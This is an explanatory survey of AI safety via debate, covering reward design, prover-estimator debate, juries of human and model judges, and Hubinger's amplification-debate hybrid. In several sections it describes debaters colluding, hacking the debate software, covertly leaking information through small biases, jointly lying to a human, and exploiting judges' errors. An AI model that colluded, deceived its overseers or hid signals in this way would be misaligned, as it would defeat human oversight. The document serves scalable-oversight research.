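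Kovařík dealt with the first problem by running two copies of the optimiser and rewarding the one with the better answer, since people find it easier to compare two options than to score one. For the second problem, he had one copy, B, look for flaws in the answer of the other copy, A. If the judge accepts a flaw that B points out, B gets 1 and A gets 0; otherwise the scores are reversed. This gives B too much of an advantage, because some things look like flaws but aren't, so A needs a chance to reply. Combining the two fixes produces AI safety via debate.

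The result is safer than the original oracle, but Kovařík didn't claim it was always safe. He wasn't sure debate could convince a medieval judge that the Earth goes round the Sun. He suggested using debate only for questions where we have strong reasons, ideally a proof, to trust it. Mathematical proofs might qualify, but deciding the future of the universe probably wouldn't.

In this account, B's role is to stop harmful answers, and anything that gives B a reason to keep quiet removes that protection. Kovařík considered two changes that would probably make human discussions more productive. One penalises both debaters if the debate is inconclusive, and the other rewards both if they each propose good solutions.

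For the first, he imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10 percent risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater's chance of winning is 50 percent without mentioning the flaw, and 55 percent after mentioning it if the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.545, which is more than the 0.5 for staying silent. If confusion means that both debaters lose, the last term disappears and the value falls to 0.495. The debater then does better by staying silent, so the judge never hears about the flaw.

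Kovařík expected any departure from fully opposed rewards to create a similar conflict between exposing the opponent's flaws and protecting the total the two debaters share. He suggested testing a proposed change by imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people and asking whether the change gives them a conflict of interest. He did not object to changes like cross-examination, which makes inconsistencies easier to expose and keeps the rewards opposed.

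Kovařík's argument concerns using debate to check the answers of a system that might give harmful ones. He accepted that other uses of argument, such as improving a judge's reasoning, might benefit from penalising both sides for causing confusion. He mainly asked designers to state which use they have in mind. In a later protocol called disagreement resolution, two advisers cooperate rather than compete to find the point on which they differ.

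### Unequal roles with opposite rewards

If penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate encourages silence, the rules can instead give the loss to the one who made the claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol that does this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, giving the debaters very different roles but keeping their rewards opposed.

Researchers changed the rules of debate to deal with a problem that Barnes and colleagues had found, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate. Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice falsely claims it is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and the large number into intervals and claims that no interval contains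 a factor. Bob knows she is lying, but under the older rules he has to say which claim is false, and he can only guess.

In the new protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer using Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small opening payment if it matches hers.
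2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The protocol compares these new estimates with Bob's estimate for the original claim. If they disagree in the direction Alice predicted, she gains, and if they disagree in the other direction, she loses.
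5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, the comparison is with a human judgment.

Alice's reward in round k is r^k × a × (m − p), and Bob loses whatever she gains. Here p is Bob's earlier estimate, and a is −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether Alice called it too high, about right or too low. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's new probabilities, and m is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Because the rounds count down and r is less than 1, the factor r^k makes the stakes grow from round to round. Suppose Bob gave a claim 90 percent, but his estimates for its parts imply only 60 percent. On average, Alice gains 0.3 × r^k from Bob if she said he was too high and loses the same amount to him if she said he was too low. If she said he was about right, neither gets anything.

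These rewards sum to zero in every round. The opening reward is less clear, because the summary of the protocol gives it to Alice without subtracting it from Bob's total. The proofs do subtract it, so the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed is zero-sum throughout. The difference matters for training, because without the subtraction Bob would lose nothing by agreeing with a false answer, provided Alice never challenged his estimates, and Alice would keep the reward.

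The protocol lets Bob express that he knows a claim is flawed but not where the flaw is. Suppose Alice divides a claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each one a 99 percent chance of being true and still be certain that they aren't all true, because his later estimates can depend on the earlier ones. Alice then has to find a probability that is badly wrong. She will almost certainly choose a true subclaim, for which Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she earns very little. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one in 10,000.

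Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her expected reward close to the opening payment multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. They also proved that an honest Alice can get nearly all of the opening payment whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must eventually return to the truth or face the human judgment, and Alice then gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

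If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds with his best one, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. Developers could approximate it by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which has since been corrected.

Stability means that small changes in Bob's probabilities can't have a large effect on the conclusion. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an argument in which 90 percent confidence in each subclaim should produce something like 95 percent confidence in the whole. This is possible when there are many independent pieces of evidence. A long proof is unstable because one false step ruins it. If a proof has 100 steps and Bob gives each an independent 99 percent chance of being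 right, he can give the whole proof only about a 37 percent chance. Alice may therefore fail to earn her reward for a correct proof. The protocol allows this to avoid accepting false arguments, since it can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one.

Beth Barnes, who had described the original problem, was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change people's views on whether hidden flaws are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. In her reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, she said she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She wanted a way to tell arguments that hide a flaw from honest ones that are also long and fragile. She had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw.

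The proof also shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. Constructing it requires the true answers at every step, which nobody would have in practice, so ordinary training would have to find such a strategy another way. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. Irving added that Bob has to know what Alice knows, for instance by being a copy of the same model. A much stronger Alice might steer the argument in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

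Bob's job is like the predictor's in Hubinger's market making, except that Bob estimates whether claims are true rather than what a person will end up believing.

### When debaters want more than to win

A debate's designer controls the scores, but training may produce debaters that pursue something other than their scores. One reply to Kovařík called "winning the debate" a leaky abstraction, meaning it hides physical details that might matter to a powerful system. Suppose each debater's goal is to raise the voltage on a wire in its own circuits, and the judge's switch sends a pulse to one wire or the other. The debaters are rivals as long as the judge only uses the switch. But they would both gain if they persuaded the judge to pull out the two wires and connect them to a high-voltage supply.

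Two debaters could also learn different goals from the same training. In another of the critic's examples, one debater comes to want human DNA near the button that records the verdict, and the other wants no electricity to flow through the button's wire. They could cooperate by unplugging the button and ramming it into the judge. Even debaters with exactly opposite goals may cooperate if their beliefs differ. Kovařík agreed and gave an example in which one person thinks a sweet is chocolate and someone who hates that person thinks it is poison, so both are happy for the first person to eat it.

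Kovařík replied that designers face three separate problems. The first is making sure that the debaters want only to be chosen as the winner, and pursue this only with words. The second is making sure that they do it by persuading the judge that their answers are better, without cooperating to get a reward for both. The third is making sure that the judge ends up believing only safe and useful things. His argument for opposed rewards was about the second. He thought the first arises for any advanced AI system, and that a designer who relies on the other debater to solve it has already made a mistake. Using copies of one model would remove most differences in goals and beliefs, but it wouldn't help if some attempts to manipulate the judge are easier to carry out than to prevent.

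Irving and colleagues had described a similar failure, in which a misaligned Alice hacks the software that runs the debate so that both debaters win forever. They noted that Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but if he cares about future debates, he has to weigh one win now against winning all of them. They recognised that debate would be safer if debaters stayed honest throughout training, and also if it could correct a debater that suddenly stopped being honest. If only the first holds, they wrote, the system probably won't recover from a large disturbance.

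A debater can also pursue a private goal without help from its opponent. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, gave a debater a payoff of Φ + λΨ, where Φ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Ψ measures success at a private goal, and λ is the goal's weight. One debater's gain in Ψ need not be the other's loss, so the game can be zero-sum in wins but not overall. Their example of a private goal is revealing information that the judge didn't ask for. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater might argue truthfully that it is, while selecting evidence that suggests neglected maintenance was to blame.

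This problem has been studied in an existing protocol for checking a long computation with random steps. Alice reports the probability that each step produces a 1, and the protocol uses that probability to draw the result. An honest Bob makes his own estimates and can stop the debate if hers looks wrong, in which case the judge checks that step. Suppose Alice knows a secret that is either +1 or −1, and shifts every report up or down by a small amount, Δ, to match it. The judge has to allow some error because every estimate comes from a limited sample, so a small enough shift goes unpunished.

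Holland and colleagues proved that if Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs 1. Here d is at least 150 and is larger for computations that are more sensitive to errors in single steps. The amount she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the judge could work out the whole secret. With d at 150, for example, she can safely shift each probability by almost 1 in 2,400. Each step is then like flipping a very slightly biased coin, and the bias would take several million steps to become clear. Debates could be this long, because the protocol is designed to check computations too long for the judge to follow.

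Their partial remedy lets Bob also challenge the average error over the last W steps, where a constant shift remains after random errors, which tend to cancel out, have mostly done so. A debater that shifts every report by 1/(d√W) or more then wins at most one time in 150, whereas an unbiased debater arguing for a true claim wins at least 60 percent of the time. Once W exceeds 256, this threshold falls below the range that was previously safe for Alice. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. Bob must still make the challenge, and the proofs assume that he is honest. Holland and colleagues did not model a Bob who shares Alice's private goal and would therefore have a reason to let the shift pass.

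*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies debaters who all share a goal. In its model, several AI agents know the right answer to a question and the human doesn't. The agents announce their answers in turn, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer without a debate and picks one agent at random as the winner. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds. The human then chooses the better-supported answer and picks a winner at random from the agents who gave it.

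An agent receives 1 if the human picks it, plus ε if the human's answer is right. The human picks exactly one agent, so when ε is 0 the payoffs always add to 1 and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. If ε is positive, the agents share an interest in the human being right, and if it is negative, they share an interest in the human being wrong. A second number, λ, is positive when evidence for the true answer is slightly more persuasive than evidence for a false one, and negative when it is slightly less persuasive.

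Sornwanee proved two results for questions with two possible answers, assuming λ and ε are small and every agent plays its best move at every point. If the truth is easier to argue for but the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong, an even number of agents will all give the right answer, and an odd number will all give the wrong one. If the truth is harder to argue for but the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, an odd number will all give the right answer, and an even number will all give the wrong one.

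In the first case, with two agents, the first tells the truth because it expects the second to expose a lie. By telling the truth after the first has lied, the second would win the debate and receive 1 + ε, while joining the lie would earn it only half a win on average. With three agents, whichever answer has two supporters wins. If the first tells the truth, the second can safely lie, because the third will then choose between two equal sides and prefer the one that leaves the human wrong. The first agent expects to be outvoted, so it lies too. This can happen without any agreement between the agents, though groups of three or more can also form explicit coalitions.

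For two debaters, the outcome depends on whether the truth is easier to argue for, which is close to the central claim of Irving and colleagues. But this holds only while the common interest is small, and Sornwanee's result for two agents requires ε to be between −1/4 and 1/4. Under the same payoffs, if the agents' shared interest in the human being wrong is strong enough that ε falls below −1/2, refuting a lie earns the second agent 1 + ε, which is less than the 1/2 it expects from joining in. Both agents then lie, and because they agree, the human never hears a debate.

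## What changes with more than two debaters or more than one judge?

In Sornwanee's model, adding one agent can turn a truthful group into one that lies. Most versions of debate avoid this problem by having only two debaters, but Irving and colleagues sketched one design with many more. They also suggested letting several judges vote on the same debate. Adding judges leaves the debaters' rewards opposed, so it gives the debaters no new reason to collude, but it only helps if the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

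### New debaters at every step

A debater who makes an honest mistake early has a reason to keep defending it, because admitting it might let the opponent win. To remove this pressure, Irving and colleagues proposed using a new pair of debaters for every step. For example, one Alice and Bob each make a statement at step 2, and a different Alice and Bob do the same at step 7. The judge reads all the statements and picks a winner for each pair. The Alice at step 7 can admit that the Alice at step 2 was wrong without losing anything herself.

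The game stays zero-sum within each pair, so every debater still has an opponent who gains by exposing it. But the judge now has to decide which of two statements made mid-debate was better, which can be much harder than deciding who won overall. Finding good strategies is also harder. A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time if the game is small enough to write out as a table. With more players, the problem moves into a larger class, PPAD, whose hardest problems have no known fast general solution. Irving and colleagues added that the most impressive results from training AI systems against each other had all come from zero-sum self-play.

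They still thought the design might be stronger than ordinary debate if these difficulties could be solved. It can reproduce any two-player debate by giving every Alice the same score, and they knew of no natural way for a two-player debate to reproduce it.

Some other variations keep two debaters but correct for speaking order. In the digit experiment with six pixels, the honest debater won 90.4 percent of games when it moved second and 87.4 percent when it moved first. Both debaters could make their statements at the same time. They could also hold two debates with the order reversed and ask the judge who did better overall, though this doubles the reading. Or the judge could award points and give one side a fixed head start, as in Go, where the second player receives an extra 6.5 points.

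### Two against one

With three debaters, Alice and Bob can both gain from Carol's loss, even though the three rewards add to zero.

Adding a third player can make a game zero-sum without removing the incentive to collude. In the game with a bonus for honesty, from the discussion of collusion, Alice and Bob have both lied, and each receives a bonus if neither exposes the other. A bonus of 1.5 is large enough to keep them both silent. Now add Carol, whose reward always brings the total to zero. When Alice and Bob stay silent, they get 1.5 each and Carol gets −3. Otherwise, Carol gets 0. The game is now zero-sum, but Alice and Bob face the same choices and rewards as before, so mutual silence is still a Nash equilibrium. A third player can make any two-player game zero-sum in this way.

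Carol has no moves in that game, but giving her some doesn't necessarily protect her. Suppose each of three debaters attacks one of the other two. If two of them attack the third, the judge stops believing the third, who loses 1, and the two attackers gain 0.5 each. If each debater receives one attack, everyone gets 0.

| Alice attacks | Bob attacks | Carol attacks | Alice, Bob, Carol receive |
|---|---|---|---|
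| Carol | Carol | Alice or Bob | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Bob | Carol | Alice | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bob | Carol | Bob | 0.5, −1, 0.5 |

If Alice and Bob both attack Carol, she loses 1 whatever she does. Alice already gets 0.5, and she can't get more by turning on Bob. The same is true of Bob, so their alliance is an equilibrium. The rewards don't depend on who is telling the truth, so if Carol is the only honest debater, Alice and Bob can still beat her by attacking her and not each other.

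The judge in this game counts accusations without checking them. A judge who could verify Carol's reply would break the alliance, but people want to use debate for questions where the judge can check very little. The judge may then mistake agreement between two speakers for independent confirmation, especially if the judge doesn't know that they are copies of the same model.

Even without alliances, a third debater can weaken the incentive to catch lies. Suppose Alice gives up 0.6 points by using a statement to expose Bob's lie instead of supporting her own answer. Bob then loses 1 point. With two debaters, Alice receives that point and comes out 0.4 ahead. With three, she might have to share it equally with Carol, which would leave her 0.1 behind, so Alice and Carol would each prefer that the other expose Bob. The judge could give the whole point to whoever found the lie, but would then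 have to decide which statement in a long exchange deserved the credit.

### Is a third position worth the extra reading?

The obvious reason to add a debater is to give the judge another answer to consider. If a question has five plausible answers and the two debaters defend two wrong ones, even a perfect judge can't pick the right answer.

In the original game, the best answer shouldn't go undefended, because Bob can win by naming a better answer than Alice's. A third debater is therefore unnecessary if Bob knows the best answer and is free to defend it. In many experiments he isn't free to, because the researchers assign an answer to each debater. Bob might also not know the best answer if he and Alice are copies of a model that has overlooked it, but a third copy would probably overlook it too. Extra debaters are most likely to help when they have different knowledge or training. Hubinger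 claimed that market making could cover every position without adding debaters.

The extra reading for the judge is easier to estimate. Carro and colleagues gave each of their two debaters three turns, limited to 100 words each to keep the human judges' attention, so a judge had to read at most 600 words. Five debaters with the same allowance would produce up to 1,500 words. If every pair debated separately, there would be ten debates and up to 6,000 words.

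Many experiments with three or more language models don't test this trade-off, because the models discuss a question and settle on an answer without a separate judge.

### When a majority vote helps

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among judges to counter belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They also suggested giving more weight to better judges. Developers could identify better judges by comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority's, or with separate tests. Earlier psychological research had partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

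If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3 percent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 percent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100 percent as more such judges are added, provided that each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. For example, the majority of three independent judges who are each right 40 percent of the time is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

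If the judges always make the same mistakes, they vote identically and stay at 70 percent. Partly shared mistakes can be worse. Suppose half the questions are easy, and each judge has a 95 percent chance of getting them right. The other half involve a common misconception, and each judge's chance falls to 45 percent. A single judge still averages 70 percent, but a jury no longer improves much on that.

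| Number of judges | Independent errors | Common misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 50% |

A large jury nearly always reaches the verdict most people would give, so it is almost always right on questions most people judge correctly and almost always wrong on the rest. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates random errors from systematic ones by modeling a person's answers to a question as random draws, with a fixed probability for each answer. Collecting more answers averages out the random errors, but if people are systematically wrong about the question, it makes the wrong verdict more likely.

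Whether judges' errors are mostly individual or mostly shared depends on why they go wrong. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as causes. Voting may partly cancel out beliefs that vary from person to person, but it won't cancel out a bias that most people have.

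Model judges can easily share errors, because a developer may build a jury by running one model several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports tests of such juries on judging tasks without debates. In one test with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 46.3 percent with one judge, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. A formula that allowed for the correlation between the judges' errors predicted jury accuracy to within two percentage points. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt. Stronger models were less biased, but one, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

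A single faulty judge is a different problem, which a better method of combining scores can solve. Suppose four judges score an answer 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10, and a fifth malfunctions and gives it 0. The average falls from 7.5 to 6, but the median, the middle score, falls only to 7. If scores have no upper or lower limit, one judge can move the average by any amount. *RoPoLL* presents a way of combining model judges' scores that tolerates faults in up to half the jury, including deliberate attempts to distort the result. A plain majority vote already limits each judge's influence to one vote. Neither method can correct an error that most of the jury shares.

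### Judges that a debater can exploit

Shared errors are more dangerous when a debater is looking for them. Winning by exploiting the judge's beliefs or biases is called judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

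A recursive debate repeatedly divides a claim into smaller ones until the judge has to settle just one, as in the prime-counting game. Suppose judges are right about 95 percent of these small claims. If a dishonest debater knows which claims judges get wrong, it can try to steer the debate towards one of them. The judges' average accuracy is then a poor guide to how often the debater will succeed. A second judge helps only if that judge would get right the claim the first judge gets wrong.

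Voudouris and colleagues also left open whether judges' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, how much a jury's diversity matters, whether judges should talk to each other, and whether people and models should sit on the same jury. Experiments by Carro and colleagues offer some early evidence on all four questions.

### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the technology wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement, speaking at the same time so neither had the advantage of replying last.

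The researchers first asked each person a more general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. Each person then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. The researchers used the answers to the general question to group people by whether their general belief was true or false. The two groups were usually similar in size, and where they weren't, the researchers randomly removed responses from the larger one. The study included 507 people across all conditions.

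Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. Accuracy among people who began with a false general belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, so most of them still chose wrongly after the debate. A jury made up mostly of such people would probably make the same mistake.

Carro and colleagues tried two kinds of discussion. In one, groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, with a researcher present to encourage everyone to contribute. In the other, one person exchanged short messages with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each arguing for one of the statements. To study voting, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted, rather than running a separate experiment.

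| Human judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The improvements in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Voting produced the highest accuracy, but most of the rise from 43.1 to 62.5 percent came from reading the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals answered correctly about 59 percent of the time after the debate, so voting seems to have added only about four percentage points. This is close to the jury theorem's prediction of about 63 percent for three independent judges with that accuracy.

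Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups a little further, from 45 to 47. Confidence also seemed informative in a pooled sample, where people were right 61.3 percent of the time after a debate, and those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0 percent of the time.

Discussion may make confidence a worse guide to accuracy. When people talked to each other after the debate, their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while their accuracy barely changed. Consultancy similarly raised confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 without improving accuracy. If a developer wants to weight votes by confidence, recording both the votes and the confidence before the judges talk would be safer.

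### Juries of models

The model judges already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues used written instructions to give each judge a true or false general belief. Each jury had three or seven members, with a majority of one. Every debate went to some juries where most members had the true belief and some where most had the false one, so by design, about half of the juries started out right.

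Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judging by majority vote, were right 50.5 percent of the time before the debate and 53.8 percent after it. Seven copies reached 56.3 percent. Neither the debate nor the extra judges made a statistically significant difference. One would expect this if most of the judges shared a false belief that the debate didn't correct, since their vote would preserve the error.

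Requiring the judges to agree made them less accurate. When three copies of the judge had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 percent after the debate to 44.0 percent after their discussion. Even when most of the copies began with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

The discussions also pressured judges who disagreed with the rest. When three-member juries had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for judges in the majority. When consensus was optional, the figures were 25.1 and 8.2 percent. Minority judges in these juries gave in even when they were right. Those with a correct answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while those with a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time.

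Carro and colleagues suggested that this might challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But it is weak evidence against debate, because the judges in these discussions weren't competing for a reward. The instructions also asked them to answer from an assigned perspective but to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons. Some may have kept false beliefs because they gave more weight to answering from their assigned perspective.

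Carro and colleagues found that diverse juries did better than juries made up of copies of one model. They drew the diverse juries' members at random from five models and gave them different demographic backgrounds to imitate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member diverse juries from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while the accuracy of juries of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. In the diverse juries, minority judges with the false belief corrected a wrong answer 27.8 percent of the time, and those with the true belief abandoned a correct one 11.1 percent of the time.

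The researchers changed the models and the imitated backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which change helped. They also didn't test a simple vote among diverse models. Such a vote would avoid the pressure to conform and might come closer to the independent errors that the jury theorem requires.

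## How did Hubinger combine debate with amplification?

Amplification gives a person an AI model to consult, then trains the model to match what the two produce together. In 2020 Hubinger proposed a debate between two such teams of human and model. Training would reward the model for winning the debate as well as for matching the team's output.

### How amplification works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) introduced the method as iterated amplification. A human expert, H, answers a question with help from several copies of a model, X. Developers train X to predict the team's answer. The improved copies then help H answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

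The team has to be better than a single copy of X, or X would have nothing to learn from it. The method also depends on H's judgment, because there is no outside measure of a good answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that H at first has to combine the answers to the smaller questions. A very capable model might later take over even choosing those questions.

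Suppose Hugh wants to know whether he can afford a week in Bali on $2,000. He asks three smaller questions: what the flights cost, what a week in a hotel costs, and what a faster passport costs. Whoever gets the hotel question splits it again into the nightly rate ($60) and the nightly tax ($5), and answers $455. The flights cost $1,100 and the passport $200, so the total is $1,755 and Hugh can afford the trip.

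At the start of training, the model might only be able to look up single prices. Hugh uses it to find the rate and the tax, and works out the hotel bill himself. After training on many such examples, the model can give the hotel bill directly. In the next cycle, Hugh asks his three questions and adds up the answers, and the model learns to give the total directly. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes described this as training the model to imitate deeper and deeper trees of questions.

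The ideal limit of amplification is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagined giving Hugh a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Hubinger noted that amplification would reach HCH only with infinite training data, model size and training time.

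Nobody knows how capable HCH would be. One reader asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity. Such a tree would use about 1.1 billion days of thought in total, but each person would have only one, and the reader objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Hubinger raised a similar concern that a tree of people might not be able to reproduce the flash of insight some problems need.

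The definition also doesn't always pick out a single answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer fits the definition, because each copy repeats what the next one says. Christiano agreed that there can be many solutions, some bad, and that a designer would have to work to rule out the bad ones. One remedy is for Hugh to pass on only questions smaller than the one he received.

Debate can use the same tree of questions. Amplification trains a model to imitate every part of the tree, while two debaters follow a single path down it to a claim that a person can check. Barnes told Filan that this makes debate much easier to study with people, since a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who don't know the whole context, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. Debate can also find mistakes deep in the tree that may never come up in amplification's training, because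 a debater who knows about a mistake has a reason to steer the argument there.

### A debate between amplified models

Christiano suspected that a version of HCH built from a system trained only to predict a human's answers would be less capable than the underlying predictor. He thought a version trained by reinforcement learning, to maximise a human's evaluation of its answers, probably could match the underlying system. But a model trained on that reward might also learn things that people don't want. Hubinger had been sceptical of adding such rewards to amplification, but in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) he suggested that a reward for winning debates might avoid some of the problems.

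His notation treats the human as a function that takes a question and returns an answer. If H is the human, M the model and Q a question, the amplified model is:

Amp(H, M)(Q) = H("How would you answer Q if you could consult M?")

Both debaters are amplified models, so each argument is what a person would say with M's help. The training procedure goes as follows:

1. The procedure draws a question, Q, and starts an empty record of the debate, S.
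2. The amplified model gives the next argument about Q, having seen S.
3. The procedure adds the argument to S, along with a trace of how the amplified model produced it. The trace contains whatever transparency tools would need to inspect that process.
4. The amplified model decides whether the argument is a sufficient answer to Q. If not, the procedure returns to step 2 and the other side speaks.
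5. Once the debate stops, the side whose arguments were more helpful in answering Q wins. One side gave the even-numbered arguments and the other the odd-numbered ones.
6. The developer trains M on the results.

Training uses three quantities. The debate reward, R, is zero-sum, as in ordinary debate. The imitation loss, D, is the distance between M's answer to a question and the amplified model's answer, under some text distance metric. The penalty, C, is based on the amplified model's estimate of how likely M is to do something catastrophic.

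Hubinger suggested three ways to combine the debate reward with the imitation loss. The developer could weight them against each other, maximise the reward while keeping the imitation loss below some limit, or make the imitation loss part of the reward. With a weight w between 0 and 1, one way to write the first option is to train M to minimise:

w × D − (1 − w) × R + C

The method takes a lot of human labour. A debate of six arguments needs 13 answers: the six arguments, six decisions about whether to stop, and a verdict. In ordinary debate, a person gives only the verdict. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* therefore includes a rule for deciding, partly at random, whether to put each question to a human. M can answer the rest alone, for example when it is confident.

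### Which loss remains at the end

Annealing means gradually reducing the influence of one part of the training objective to zero. Annealing away the debate reward should make M approach HCH, at least in the ideal limit, while annealing away the imitation loss should make M approach whatever wins debates.

Suppose the amplified model would give a careful answer to some question, but a slicker answer would win more debates. Compared with the careful answer, the slick one raises the average debate reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the imitation loss. M does better with the slick answer when 0.5 × (1 − w) > w, or when w is below one third. M therefore ends up giving the careful answer if w rises to 1 during training and the slick one if w falls to 0, even if it saw the same questions and debates in both cases.

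Hubinger expected that developers would usually want to keep the imitation loss, because it is much easier to understand what HCH would do than what reinforcement learning will produce. This is the hybrid's main advantage over debate alone. With debate, safety depends on whether honesty is the winning strategy, but with HCH it depends on the people in the tree and the instructions they follow. Those people can still make mistakes or act badly, but developers have some control over who they are and what they do.

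The system also becomes more like ordinary debate as the debates get longer. If every debate stops after one argument, M has no opponent and the procedure is just amplification. Hubinger liked that this shift could happen automatically, with the debate continuing only when amplification hasn't produced a good enough answer.

This approach works only if the amplified model can recognise a bad answer. The team that gives the first argument also decides whether it is sufficient, so a convincing mistake could end the debate before an opponent can expose it, which is when an opponent would be most useful. A developer could reduce the risk by forcing some debates to continue, though this would take more human time.

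In his overview, Hubinger also considered an alternative to annealing, in which the model maximises its reward while staying within a fixed distance of HCH. This would keep some of the benefit of the reward, but its safety would depend on how the developer measures distance and on whether small departures from HCH are harmless. For example, a measure that counts differing words would treat "Your passport will arrive in time" and "Your passport will not arrive in time" as nearly the same. Because nobody can run HCH to make the comparison, the developer would in practice have to limit the distance from the current amplified model, which might itself be some way from HCH.

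### What the debate reward adds

When a commenter asked why amplification needed a reward at all, Hubinger agreed that he was trying to deal with imperfect imitation. A model that can't reproduce the amplified model's answer exactly will get something wrong, and the imitation loss may not train it to get the important parts right. A student copying a proof might reproduce nearly every line and still miss the step the proof depends on. An opponent who attacks that step gives the student a reason to learn it.

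The reward could also lead M to find arguments that people wouldn't have thought of. Because M earns the reward only through a human who uses its answers, it has to learn to present information in a form people can use. Hubinger thought this might make the model considerably more transparent, and so easier to oversee.

Hubinger warned that rewarding M for answers that change a human's behaviour could encourage it to trick the human. The reward also works against myopia. A model is myopic in this sense if it chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and not by the answer's later consequences. Hubinger hoped that developers could rule out deception by checking that a model is myopic, but this would be harder to check in a model that plans several arguments ahead to win a debate.

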